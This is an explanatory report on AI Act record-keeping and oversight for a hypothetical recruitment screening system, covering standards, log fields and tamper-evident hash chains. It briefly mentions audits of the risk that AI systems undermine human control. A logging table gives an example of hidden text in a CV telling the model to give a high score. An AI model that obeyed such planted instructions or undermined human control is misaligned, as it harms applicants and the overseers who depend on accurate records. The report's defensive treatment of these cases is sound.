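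In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive wider access, similar to an employee's. In November, METR published two assessments based on extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. The wider access let METR check far more for itself, but readers had to take more of its findings on trust.

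Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has, and that its social ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a workspace with some of them. These ties are a weakness, but they have not stopped METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

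Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk that an AI system might try to undermine human control, because there are no settled methods for measuring it and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. Recruitment screening is easier to audit, because an auditor can count skipped reviews and have other recruiters reassess rejected applications, provided that the employer kept the records and shares them.

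## What the frameworks leave open, and the standards being written to settle it

An employer that followed all five frameworks would still have to decide how carefully a recruiter must review a score. The table compares the frameworks on seven points. "Specified" means the text sets a definite rule. "Left to risk assessment" means the text covers the point but lets the organisation decide, based on its risks, purposes or commitments. "Silent" means the text has no rule on it.

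| | EU AI Act | GDPR | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events to record | Left to risk assessment, within three stated purposes | Silent | Silent | Left to risk assessment | Left to risk assessment |
| Detail of each entry | Silent | Left to risk assessment, but only necessary personal data | Silent | Left to risk assessment | Silent |
| Protection against alteration | Silent | Left to risk assessment | Silent | Left to risk assessment | Left to risk assessment |
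| Retention | Specified: at least six months for logs | Left to risk assessment, but no longer than necessary | Silent | Left to risk assessment | Left to risk assessment |
| Who may read the records | Specified for authorities | Specified for authorities and the person concerned | Silent | Left to risk assessment | Left to risk assessment |
| Who must review | Specified: competent, trained people with authority | Silent | Left to risk assessment | Left to risk assessment | Silent |
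| What level of oversight is good enough | Left to risk assessment | Silent | Left to risk assessment | Left to risk assessment | Silent |

Only four of the table's 35 cells are "specified", and the rules in those four are partial. The AI Act gives authorities access to logs but has no rule on which of the employer's staff may open them. It requires competent overseers, but a junior recruiter and a head of department could both qualify. The table leaves out the Act's stricter rules for remote biometric identification.

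No framework specifies what level of oversight is good enough, so none sets a minimum review time or a maximum error rate for judging the forty seconds spent on the logistics planner. The GDPR guidelines come closest, with their test of real influence on the result.

### Claims that go beyond the texts

Article 12 of the AI Act does not require immutable or tamper-evident logs, contrary to one claim about it. It has no rule on protecting entries once the system has recorded them. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. That might justify protecting the log too, but the article specifies no technique for doing so. Checking for tamper-evident logs, as Buscemi and colleagues propose, is a sensible way to test a system, but a provider that relied on ordinary access controls would not breach the wording of Article 12.

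Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output of a high-risk system, though some claim it does. In hiring, the pressure to involve a person in each decision comes mostly from the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions.

The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for covering the AI Act's duty on quality management, though some companies may still present a certificate as proof of compliance with the Act. It ruled this way because the standard and the Act differ in their overall objective and in how they define "risk". The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Under the standard, a company could therefore accept the loss of some good applicants as a business risk, but the Act would also require the provider to consider the harm to those applicants.

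### The case for and against open wording

The main argument for open wording is that one law has to cover very different technologies. Article 12 applies to both CV-screening tools and AI in medical devices. Fields that suit CV screening, such as the version of the job description, would be useless for a medical device. A detailed list of fields would also go out of date quickly, and changing it would take new legislation.

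Open wording also lets organizations apply the requirements proportionately. An employer that receives 40 applications a day does not need the same oversight arrangements as a job portal that ranks millions of people, and a small provider might not be able to afford what the portal needs.

The argument against leaving the requirements open is that nobody knows in advance what will satisfy an authority. A provider that logs too little risks a fine under the AI Act, and if it logs too much personal data, it or its customer may breach the GDPR. Careful companies have to pay lawyers for an opinion that an authority may later reject.

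Open wording also lets providers interpret requirements in their own favour, particularly where they assess their own systems. Suppose one provider logs only scores, while its competitor also logs model versions, when a recruiter opened the CV, and the final decision. Both can sign the same declaration of conformity and use the same CE marking, and the first product is probably cheaper to build. An authority might eventually reject the first provider's interpretation, but the missing entries could not be recovered, including any that could have answered the logistics planner.

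The case for open wording is much stronger if an independent body supplies the detail before systems go on sale. In EU product law, harmonised standards are meant to do this.

### How a standard becomes a way to comply

Since 1985, the EU has limited many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. The AI Act follows this model. The Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

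The Commission begins by sending a request to the standards organisations. In May 2023, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed this deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas in which the Commission requested standards, including logging, human oversight, risk management and quality management. All ten concern AI systems or their providers rather than the employer's own duties under Article 26, so the standards are unlikely to settle how much time a recruiter needs for each application. Employers may benefit indirectly if the standards lead providers to write better instructions.

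JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Seven Commission officials attend as observers, who can explain the law but do not vote or write the text. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and how the standards fitted together.

Each draft then goes to public enquiry. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by the standards expert Adam Leon Smith, explains that countries had twelve weeks to vote and comment on the quality management draft. Organisations with liaison or partner status could also comment, including the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, the network of equality bodies. Members normally hold a formal vote on the revised text before publication.

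A published standard has legal effect under the AI Act only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and its own request. Among other criteria, the text should "leave no room for arbitrary choices" and tests should be reproducible. According to Smith, a harmonised standard therefore can't let a provider choose from a list of controls, which ISO/IEC 42001 allows.

Another criterion is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This seems to limit what a standard on human oversight can require. It could require a screen that helps a recruiter understand a low score, but it could not easily set how many recruiters the employer must hire. The Commission presumably applies the criterion less strictly to quality management, which is about how a company works.

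If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity: authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. An annex to the standard shows which clauses correspond to which requirements. Providers may comply in another way, but they must then show for themselves that they meet the requirements.

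The European Parliament and EU countries can formally object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. If the standards are inadequate, the Commission can also write its own "common specifications" under Article 41. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but was considering guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards.

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

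EN 18286 covers the quality management systems of AI providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first published standard to support the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

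CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *prEN 18286*, concerns Article 17 of the Act. Smith points out that quality here means compliance with the provider's obligations under the Act, so a provider could have an excellent quality management system in the ordinary sense and still fall short. The draft's contents list includes sections on documented information and on roles, responsibility and authorities. The draft also had annexes that matched its structure to ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, so companies that already use those can probably keep many of their procedures.

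Since October 2026, EN 18286 has given a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the EU AI Act, but not with the Act as a whole. The provider in the running case could follow the standard perfectly and still have to prove by other means that its logs satisfy Article 12 and its override button satisfies Article 14. Some early publicity overstated what the standard does. *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), published on 23 July by BSI, the UK's national standards body, described it as providing "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The Commission had not yet cited the standard, so at that point it gave no presumption.

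### Where the other standards stand

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. According to European Parliament Research, the standards other than EN 18286 were still in development in October 2026, so none had yet been eligible for citation.

| Standard | Subject | Latest stage | Cited in the Official Journal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026 | Yes, in October 2026 |
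| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry closed on 20 August 2026 | No |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 | No |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry closed on 30 July 2026 | No |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Final draft | No |

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the closing dates for logging and risk management. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the entry for the draft from the German standards body DIN, gives the date for human oversight. Dates can differ between countries.

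Two of the standards in the table cover logging because the work is split between the international and European levels. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical foundation, while prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. The international standard had reached its final draft stage by June 2026. A provider that followed only ISO/IEC 24970 might have a good log, but to gain the presumption of conformity it would need to follow the European standard, once that standard is cited.

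EN 18286 took 265 days to go from the close of its enquiry on 22 January 2026 to its citation taking effect on 14 October. If the other standards take as long, the Commission would cite the logging standard in mid-May 2027 and the oversight standard at the end of June 2027, about five months before the duties for recruitment systems start. This estimate rests on one case and could easily be wrong in either direction.

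Even on that timetable, the provider in the running case will probably design its logging functions before it knows the final text, because it launches its system in January 2028. It could build to the draft and leave room for extra fields, since adding a field before launch is much easier than recovering events that the system never recorded.

### The accelerated procedure

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to make up for the missed deadlines with exceptional measures intended to make key standards available by the end of 2026, as described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The technical boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the work. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the ordinary working groups for information and final comments.

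The public enquiry remained, but CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote if the enquiry's outcome was positive. If they skipped it, JTC 21 would address the comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing straight after publication. Danish Standards reported that EN 18286 did go through a formal vote.

CEN and CENELEC defended the procedure as balancing timely delivery and inclusiveness. Providers need the standards before the duties start, and an imperfect text may be more useful than none. But postponing the comments could let flaws into the published standard. If an equality body pointed out during the enquiry that a logging clause would leave no record of recruiters' decisions, and the members still voted in favour, CEN and CENELEC could publish the clause unchanged. Providers could then build systems around it, and if the Commission cited the standard,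 those systems would have a presumption of conformity.

### The dispute over transparency

In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about how these standards are drafted. It argued that a few large companies dominated the process, and that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of participating consultants, and the minutes and working documents.

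The European Commission replied that it did not hold the experts' affiliations, because the drafting platform shows only which national body appointed each person. The participants' code of conduct also restricts them from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The survey does not establish that interests are balanced, because independent experts may have industry clients and a headcount does not show who writes the text.

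The legal dispute is about when a standard becomes law. The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission argues that this applies only after a standard has been cited, so the public would gain a right to the text only after the choices in it had been made. It also argues that releasing drafts or minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their members. DIN charges at least EUR 105.20 for the draft on human oversight.

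The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them.

The European Ombudsman nevertheless asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent, as announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. Her decision encourages the Commission to use the means at its disposal to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, but these are suggestions that the Commission can decline. The enquiries on logging and human oversight had also closed by then, so any change may come too late for people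 who wanted to know who was shaping those drafts while they could still comment.

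## Which events an AI system logs and what each entry holds

The EU AI Act requires a screening system to record events automatically, but the provider has to work out which events to record and what to write about each one. The November 2025 draft of the standard ISO/IEC 24970 and the May 2026 draft of its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, give more detail, but the wording of both may still change.

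### From a risk to an event

Under the ISO/IEC draft, the provider must consider risk when deciding which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events to log. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* describes a practical way to do this. The provider defines the system's purpose, conditions of use and planned changes, then lists situations that could create a risk or lead to a substantial modification. For each situation, it asks the developers whether the existing logs would reveal it, weighs the burden of recording more, and sets the frequency and format of any new entries.

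For example, the provider might list the risk that its system misreads foreign job titles and scores those applicants too low. If the existing log holds only final scores, nobody can tell whether a low score comes from a misread title or a weak application. The provider could therefore define a new event for when the software fails to match a job title to its list of occupations. It then adds instrumentation, which is code that detects these events while the software runs, so that the system can log each one. An analyst can later compare the scores of applicants with and without these entries.

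The European draft, prEN 18229-1, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't occur. Logging such omissions is useful for human oversight. If a recruiter rejects an applicant without opening her CV, there is no "CV opened" entry, and an auditor can easily overlook its absence. The provider can instead make the system write an entry whenever it receives a decision on a CV that nobody has opened.

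The European draft groups events by their use. Some help people analyse hazardous situations, and others point to a possible substantial modification. The rest support the provider's monitoring after launch or the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation. One event can belong to several groups. For example, a sudden fall in scores after an update could be a risk to applicants and a sign of a substantial modification, and both the provider and the deployer would want to know about it.

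The draft also has a clause on continually reassessing the list of events. For example, the provider might discover after three months that its software skips text in two-column CVs, and add an event for it. Every new event changes the structure of the log, so Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, ask how the provider will keep older entries consistent with the new structure. This is one of 488 questions they wrote for providers of hiring systems, working with a bank's developers and compliance staff.

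### How much the log should allow people to reconstruct

Under the European draft, the provider chooses a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose and risks. One test is whether a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, in which case logs must last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. An unfair rejection of a job applicant may well be irreversible, because the employer has usually filled the job by the time the applicant complains. The provider of a recruitment system might then have to plan for longer retention than the Act's six-month minimum.

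For Article 12, the draft describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction has to be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This description doesn't mention the employer or the applicant, so a log could satisfy it without recording why a recruiter rejected the logistics planner.

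### What triggers an entry

The ISO/IEC draft sorts triggers for logging into three groups.

| Group | Triggers named in the draft | Example in the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests, the outcomes of requests, transmission of user information | The system scores an application at 41 |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, out-of-domain inputs, model drift, and logging of model development for audits | A program finds hidden text in a CV telling the model to give a high score |
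| Human oversight | Not subdivided | A recruiter overrides a recommendation |

An ordinary score is presumably the outcome of a user request, so it can trigger an entry even when nothing has gone wrong.

The ISO/IEC draft also helps answer whether a recruiter's decisions belong in the system's log, which Article 12 leaves open. It gives a "user override event" as an example of an event type, and it allows users to create entries manually. A provider that follows the draft would therefore find it harder to argue that human decisions are outside the log.

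The system needs to log confirmations as well as overrides. In a year with 8,000 recommended rejections and 80 overrides, a log of overrides alone would contain no human decision for the other 7,920 applicants, including the logistics planner.

Punzi and colleagues raise a similar choice about borderline cases. A provider could log each applicant who narrowly missed the cut-off, or only unusual patterns across many applicants. Logging only patterns saves space on very large systems, but it doesn't help an applicant find out what happened to her. At 10,000 applications a year, the provider can easily log every case.

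### A complete entry for the logistics planner

Under the ISO/IEC draft, an entry can have five basic parts: a timestamp, a source identifier, an event code, the content, and a severity or priority level. The draft doesn't require a fixed structure, but an annex gives an example that providers can adapt. In the running case, the system could write the following entry when the recruiter confirms the rejection.

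| Field | Value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 11873 | Lets other entries refer to this one |
| Time of event | 2028-03-15T14:07:12+01:00 | Gives the date, time and time zone of the decision |
| Source | Recruiter review screen, version 5.1 | Identifies the component that wrote the entry |
| Event type | Recommendation confirmed | Lets an auditor count confirmations and overrides |
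| Severity | Routine | Lets engineers filter for urgent problems |
| Application | A-20417 | Links the entry to the applicant through a restricted key |
| Related entry | 11872 | Points to the moment when the system produced the score |
| Model version | Screening model 3.2, built on language model L-7 of 12 January 2028 | Identifies the software that produced the score |
| Prompt version | P-14 | Identifies the instructions that the language model received |
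| Input reference | CV version 1, job description version 7 | Identifies the documents without copying them into the log |
| Retrieved documents | Skills guide, version 4 | Identifies other material the model consulted |
| Facts used | Two years of planning experience, no shift planning found | Supports an explanation of the score |
| Output | Score 41, cut-off 60, recommendation: reject | Preserves what the recruiter saw |
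| Reviewer | R-17 | Links to the recruiter's training and authority |
| CV opened | 14:06:32 | Shows that the recruiter had the CV open for forty seconds |
| Decision | Reject | Separates the recruiter's decision from the recommendation |
| Reason | "No experience with shift planning" | Records the recruiter's own explanation at the time |

The system's output and the recruiter's decision need separate fields even when they agree. If the log contained only "rejected", a reader could not tell whether the system had recommended rejection. The reason also has to come from the recruiter. If the software fills in that field with the system's explanation and the recruiter clicks "accept", the entry is much weaker evidence of independent judgement.

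The recruiter's reason closely matches one of the facts the system used. She may have read the CV and agreed, or she may have copied the fact from the screen. The entry doesn't show which, but an auditor could check version 1 of the CV to see whether it mentions shift planning. If it does, both the system and the recruiter missed it.

A provider could follow the available lists of fields and still produce a thinner entry. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes the information the ISO/IEC draft requires. Much of it concerns errors, such as error codes, the severity of a failure and attempts to recover from it. The rest includes timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These fields would give engineers a good record of a crash, but they are less suited to recording the logistics planner's rejection, which involved no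 crash.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list that fits hiring better: the AI system's ID, a timestamp, an input reference, the output, the operator's ID and any risk flags. It calls these fields mandatory, although Article 12 prescribes no such list for recruitment systems. The list also omits the decision and the reason for it, which the applicant would probably most want to see.

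### Changes to the system need entries too

The entry above includes the model version, 3.2, but not how that version came into use. The provider needs a separate entry for each change. Punzi and colleagues suggest recording the old and new versions, the time of activation, the reason, the person who initiated the change and the components it affected. They also want providers to log the results of any tests that follow a modification.

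With such an entry for the urgent fix of 10 March 2028, an investigator could compare the logistics planner's score with the scores similar applicants received before that date. The provider could also use the entry to argue that the fix was not a substantial modification, by showing that accuracy stayed within the limits approved in the conformity assessment.

If the screening system calls another company's language model, that company may replace the model without the provider releasing a new version of the system. Punzi and colleagues therefore ask whether the log records calls to external models, the models' outputs, and their version information.

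### Timestamps, links and readable records

The ISO/IEC draft recommends timestamps on entries about events. A timestamp must record when the event happened, with accuracy and precision appropriate to the type of event. The nearest minute would be precise enough for the arrival of an application but not for a forty-second review, because rounding the start and end times could make the review appear to last no time or a full minute.

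Different clocks can cause a larger error. If the provider's server records when the CV opened and the employer's applicant database records the decision, a thirty-second difference between their clocks could make a forty-second review appear to last ten seconds or seventy. The two companies should synchronise their clocks and check them regularly. The draft also recommends a standard date format, ISO 8601, and a way to determine the time zone. Without a time zone, a reader in another country might place the decision an hour before the score.

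Entries should appear in the order of the events where technically feasible. The order is often disputed in hiring, because a second review is useless if it took place after the rejection email. A shared application number lets the employer link entries from the screening system, the applicant database and the email system.

Logging software commonly stores entries in a structured text format such as JSON, which computers can search easily and engineers can read. Compliance officers and judges usually can't read raw log files, so the employer also needs a view that puts everything about one application on a page in chronological order. It can test this view before launch by giving an application number to someone who didn't build the system and asking them to explain what happened.

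The employer has to decide who can open that page. According to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft covers who may read, write or delete logs. It lets third parties access logs only if they have the necessary permissions, keep the logs secure and confidential, and delete them when no longer needed. An outside auditor should therefore agree to these terms before receiving an export.

### How much data this creates

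In the running case, six events could apply to every application:

- the application arrives
- the software extracts the text of the CV
- a recruiter opens the CV
- the system produces a score and recommendation
- the recruiter decides
- the employer sends the applicant its answer.

With 10,000 applications, this gives 60,000 entries a year, or about 240 each working day. A second review of each of the 8,000 recommended rejections would bring the total to 68,000. Errors and updates would add relatively few.

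At a generous two kilobytes per entry, 60,000 entries take up 120 megabytes. Storing the full text that the language model received would add only about 300 megabytes a year, assuming 30 kilobytes per application. An employer of this size can't plausibly blame storage costs for leaving the model version or reason out of an entry. Personal data is a better reason to leave out the full texts.

A job portal with ten million applications would generate 60 million entries and might have to reduce how much it stores. The ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that logging can slow a system down and add costs. The portal could store its bulky documents once and refer to them by version number, as in the entry above.

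### Justifying the choices in writing

The ISO/IEC draft also sets out what the system's technical documentation must contain on logging, as far as each item applies. The provider must explain and justify:

- its criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of them to log
- the accuracy and precision of timestamps
- limits on memory, storage and processing power
- limits related to privacy.

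It must also specify how people and automated monitoring interact with the system, describe the structure of the log data, and recommend how often to monitor and log relevant events.

These justifications make omissions easier to challenge. Suppose the provider leaves recruiters' decisions out of the log and explains that the employer's applicant database stores them. The employer can check this before buying the system. If its database stores only each application's final status, without a time or a reviewer, the explanation is inadequate and the provider can still add the missing fields. Without a written explanation, the employer might not notice the gap until an applicant complained.

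The documentation must also specify what the system does when logging fails, for example because the log's memory is full. The system could stop scoring until somebody frees up space, or continue without writing entries. For hiring, stopping seems better, because a day's delay would inconvenience 40 applicants, but continuing would leave no record of how the system treated them.

### Why a saved input may not reproduce the score

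If someone asks an employer about a score, running the system again on the saved CV rarely works well, because the score depends on more than the CV.

With the model's version number, the provider can find the right test results and, if it built the model, the training data. According to the appliedAI Institute, engineers can trace a model back to its data if they track their experiments, give each dataset an identifier and number each run that produces a model. Driouich and colleagues list logs without a link to the system version as one of five common types of logging gap. Without the version, the provider may be unable to tell which of several models scored the logistics planner.

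If the system uses a language model, the score also depends on the prompt, the text containing the model's instructions. Suppose the provider first instructed the model to count experience in any planning job, then changed the prompt on 20 March to limit this to logistics. If the log doesn't identify the prompt used, nobody can tell from it which rule applied to an application.

Some systems also retrieve documents and add them to the prompt. In the running case, the document is a skills guide. If version 4 of the guide wrongly listed a driving licence as essential for planners, the model could follow its instructions perfectly and still score good applicants too low. An investigator who didn't know which version the system had used might blame the model and leave the guide uncorrected.

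Even with all of this saved, the system may not give the same answer twice. Many language models choose words partly at random. Developers can reduce the variation with a setting called temperature, or by fixing the seed, the number used to start the random choices. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open-source project for monitoring software, says only that using the same seed makes the same result "more likely". Differences in how servers do the calculations can also change an answer. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the provider can't repeat the test.

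The log therefore has to preserve the original output. Running the system again can still show how stable the score was. If twenty runs with the same model and inputs give scores between 38 and 44, chance is unlikely to explain why the applicant fell below the cut-off of 60. If the scores range from 30 to 70, the recommendation depended partly on chance, and the employer should question whether to use such a system for rejections.

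### An open format for calls to language models

OpenTelemetry provides a common vocabulary for recording what software does, so companies can use different monitoring tools without renaming every field. Its conventions for generative AI describe a call to a model as a "span", a record of one operation with its start and end times. A span for the logistics planner's score might contain these fields.

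| Information | Status in the conventions | Use in the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation and model supplier | Required | Show which kind of service the system called |
| Model requested | Required if available | Shows which model the provider asked for |
| Model that responded | Recommended | Shows which model actually produced the answer |
| Temperature | Recommended | Helps to assess how much chance affected the score |
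| Seed | Required if the request includes one | Helps with an attempt to repeat the call |
| Instructions, inputs and outputs | Optional | Preserve the prompt and the model's answer |
| Retrieved documents | Optional, on a separate span | Show whether the model received the skills guide |

The model that answers a request can differ from the one requested. In OpenTelemetry's example, a program requests "gpt-4" and the answer comes from "gpt-4-0613", a more specific version. A provider that logs only the requested name might see no change in its records when the supplier switches to a newer version. To have evidence of which model answered, the provider should always log the responding model's name, which OpenTelemetry recommends but does not require.

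By default, software following the OpenTelemetry conventions should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs, because they are often large and sensitive. A provider can choose to put them directly in the spans, or store them elsewhere and record only a reference. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, partly because it allows separate access controls. This suits recruitment, because engineers could see that a call took eight seconds without being able to read the applicant's CV.

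But a provider that installs the software and keeps the default setting may have thousands of spans and no record of any score. It would know when each call took place and roughly how much text the model processed, which helps it manage costs and delays but not answer the applicant's questions.

The convention for retrieved documents recommends logging at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document, but not a version number, so the provider should include the version in the identifier. The fields for model calls and retrievals also don't cover the human reviewer, decision or reason, so the provider has to add its own fields or link the span to an entry like the one above.

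Monitoring tools often keep only a sample of spans to save money. Sampling is reasonable for measuring average speed, but a 10% sample would probably leave out the one call that mattered to the logistics planner. Driouich and colleagues treat logging only a sample as a compliance gap. The provider should keep every span that contributed to a score.

The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a dedicated repository in June, and that on 21 August they were still in development and the new repository had no official release. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", and version 1.40 added the span for retrievals. A search for "gen_ai.provider.name" would miss older entries, so the provider should record which version of the conventions each entry follows. OpenTelemetry also has conventions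 for the tools that an AI agent uses, which matter for systems that take several steps on their own.

### How record-keeping changes the work it records

A field for reasons changes a recruiter's work as well as recording it, because she now has to think of a reason that fits the field. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) argue that record-keeping for accountability can reorganise work in ways nobody intended. They build on the computer scientist Philip Agre, who in 1993 described how organisations rearrange activities so that computers can track them.

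Agre divided this process into five phases. In the running case, the employer would first analyse a review by breaking it into units, such as opening the CV and choosing a reason. Second, it would articulate how the units fit together, for instance by requiring a reason before the decision. Third, it would impose this sequence on recruiters, and fourth, it would instrument the screen to record it. Fifth, it would elaborate on the records by studying them, combining them with other data and adjusting the process. Recruiters who used to discuss doubtful applicants with a colleague might stop, because the screen has no field for recording the conversation.

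Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries to see whether such effects occur. They recruited 400 people with software experience through Prolific, an online research platform, and selected those who reported working with or managing algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 22 said that employees had changed their behaviour. In response to a separate question, 23 said they had seen employees try to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described colleagues making "mass changes to information" to meet their targets, then reversing them after the audit.

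In the survey, 47% said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, compared with 31% who said they kept them for legal or regulatory compliance. Some respondents described colleagues as less active or depressed. An employer that introduces logs to prove oversight could therefore end up with worse reviews if recruiters feel watched and concentrate on what the log measures.

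Record-keeping is often meant to change behaviour, and 50 of the 58 respondents who reported changes in their organisation called them positive. Some said employees had become more careful or thorough. If a recruiter reads a CV properly because she has to give a reason, the applicant benefits.

The survey also can't establish how common the harm is. It relied on volunteers from an online platform, most of them with no more than five years' experience, and on their own accounts of what colleagues did. It had no comparison group of similar organisations without such records. The respondents worked with systems used for many purposes, including finance and logistics, so the finding that 23 of them had seen resistance doesn't mean 23% of recruiters would evade a log.

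Chappidi and colleagues don't propose abandoning the records, which would leave the logistics planner with no way to check how the employer treated her. They suggest safeguards, including limiting the use of records for staff surveillance and regularly checking whether the recorded categories describe the work properly. To check the categories, the employer could watch a few recruiters at work and compare what they do with the log. If half of all rejections carry the first reason on a menu, recruiters are probably choosing it for speed, and the employer should redesign the form before relying on those entries.

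## How a log can be shown to be unaltered

A log that records the right events is weak evidence if the company under examination could have rewritten it. Suppose the logistics planner complains in November 2028. The provider runs the server that holds the log, so one of its database administrators could change the time at which the recruiter opened the planner's CV from 14:06:32 to 13:58:32. The edited entry would look like any other, and a forty-second review would appear to have lasted more than eight minutes.

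None of the five frameworks prescribes a technique to guard against alteration of the log, so the provider has to choose. The options range from simple access rules to publishing a fingerprint of the log, and they work best together.

### Separate access and write-once storage

The simplest protection is to stop the people who run the screening system from editing its log. The system sends each entry immediately to a server managed by another team, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) accepts that a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine makes its more elaborate methods unnecessary. A separate server works well against an engineer who wants to hide a mistake. It is less convincing to an authority investigating the provider itself, because both teams report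 to the same directors.

Write-once storage accepts new data but prevents existing data from being overwritten. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can only reveal deletions, and that preventing them requires physical media such as write-once discs or paper printouts. An outsider still has to trust the device. Crosby and Wallach, computer scientists at Rice University, note in their slides that the security of such appliances depends on their correct operation. The provider could also copy an edited log onto a new disc and present it as the original.

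### Hash chains

A hash function turns text of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, a changed text gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash.

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

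Here e_i is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, || joins two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Suppose a log has three entries, and an administrator changes the score in the first from 41 to 31 to make the rejection look more clear-cut. An asterisk marks the altered values.

| Entry | Original hash | If the administrator changes only the entry | If she also recomputes every hash |
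|---|---|---|---|
| e_1: score 41 | h_1 = H(h_0 \|\| e_1) | H(h_0 \|\| e_1*) does not match h_1 | h_1* = H(h_0 \|\| e_1*) |
| e_2: recruiter confirms rejection | h_2 = H(h_1 \|\| e_2) | Still matches | h_2* = H(h_1* \|\| e_2) |
| e_3: system sends rejection email | h_3 = H(h_2 \|\| e_3) | Still matches | h_3* = H(h_2* \|\| e_3) |

If she replaces only h_1 with h_1*, the mismatch moves to the second entry, so she also has to recompute every later hash. This is easy because the hash function is public, and an ordinary laptop would need about a second for 60,000 entries. The resulting chain is valid, and an auditor who receives nothing else cannot tell that it has been recomputed.

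The auditor can detect the alteration if somebody outside the provider wrote down h_3 in March, because the rewritten chain ends in a different value, h_3*. Any earlier hash that covers the altered entry would also work.

A chain protects its newest entries least. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a paper on a log for AI agents, reports a test of edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A plain chain revealed the changes at every position except the last event, which has no later event to expose a change. Deleting the newest hundred entries also leaves a valid chain.

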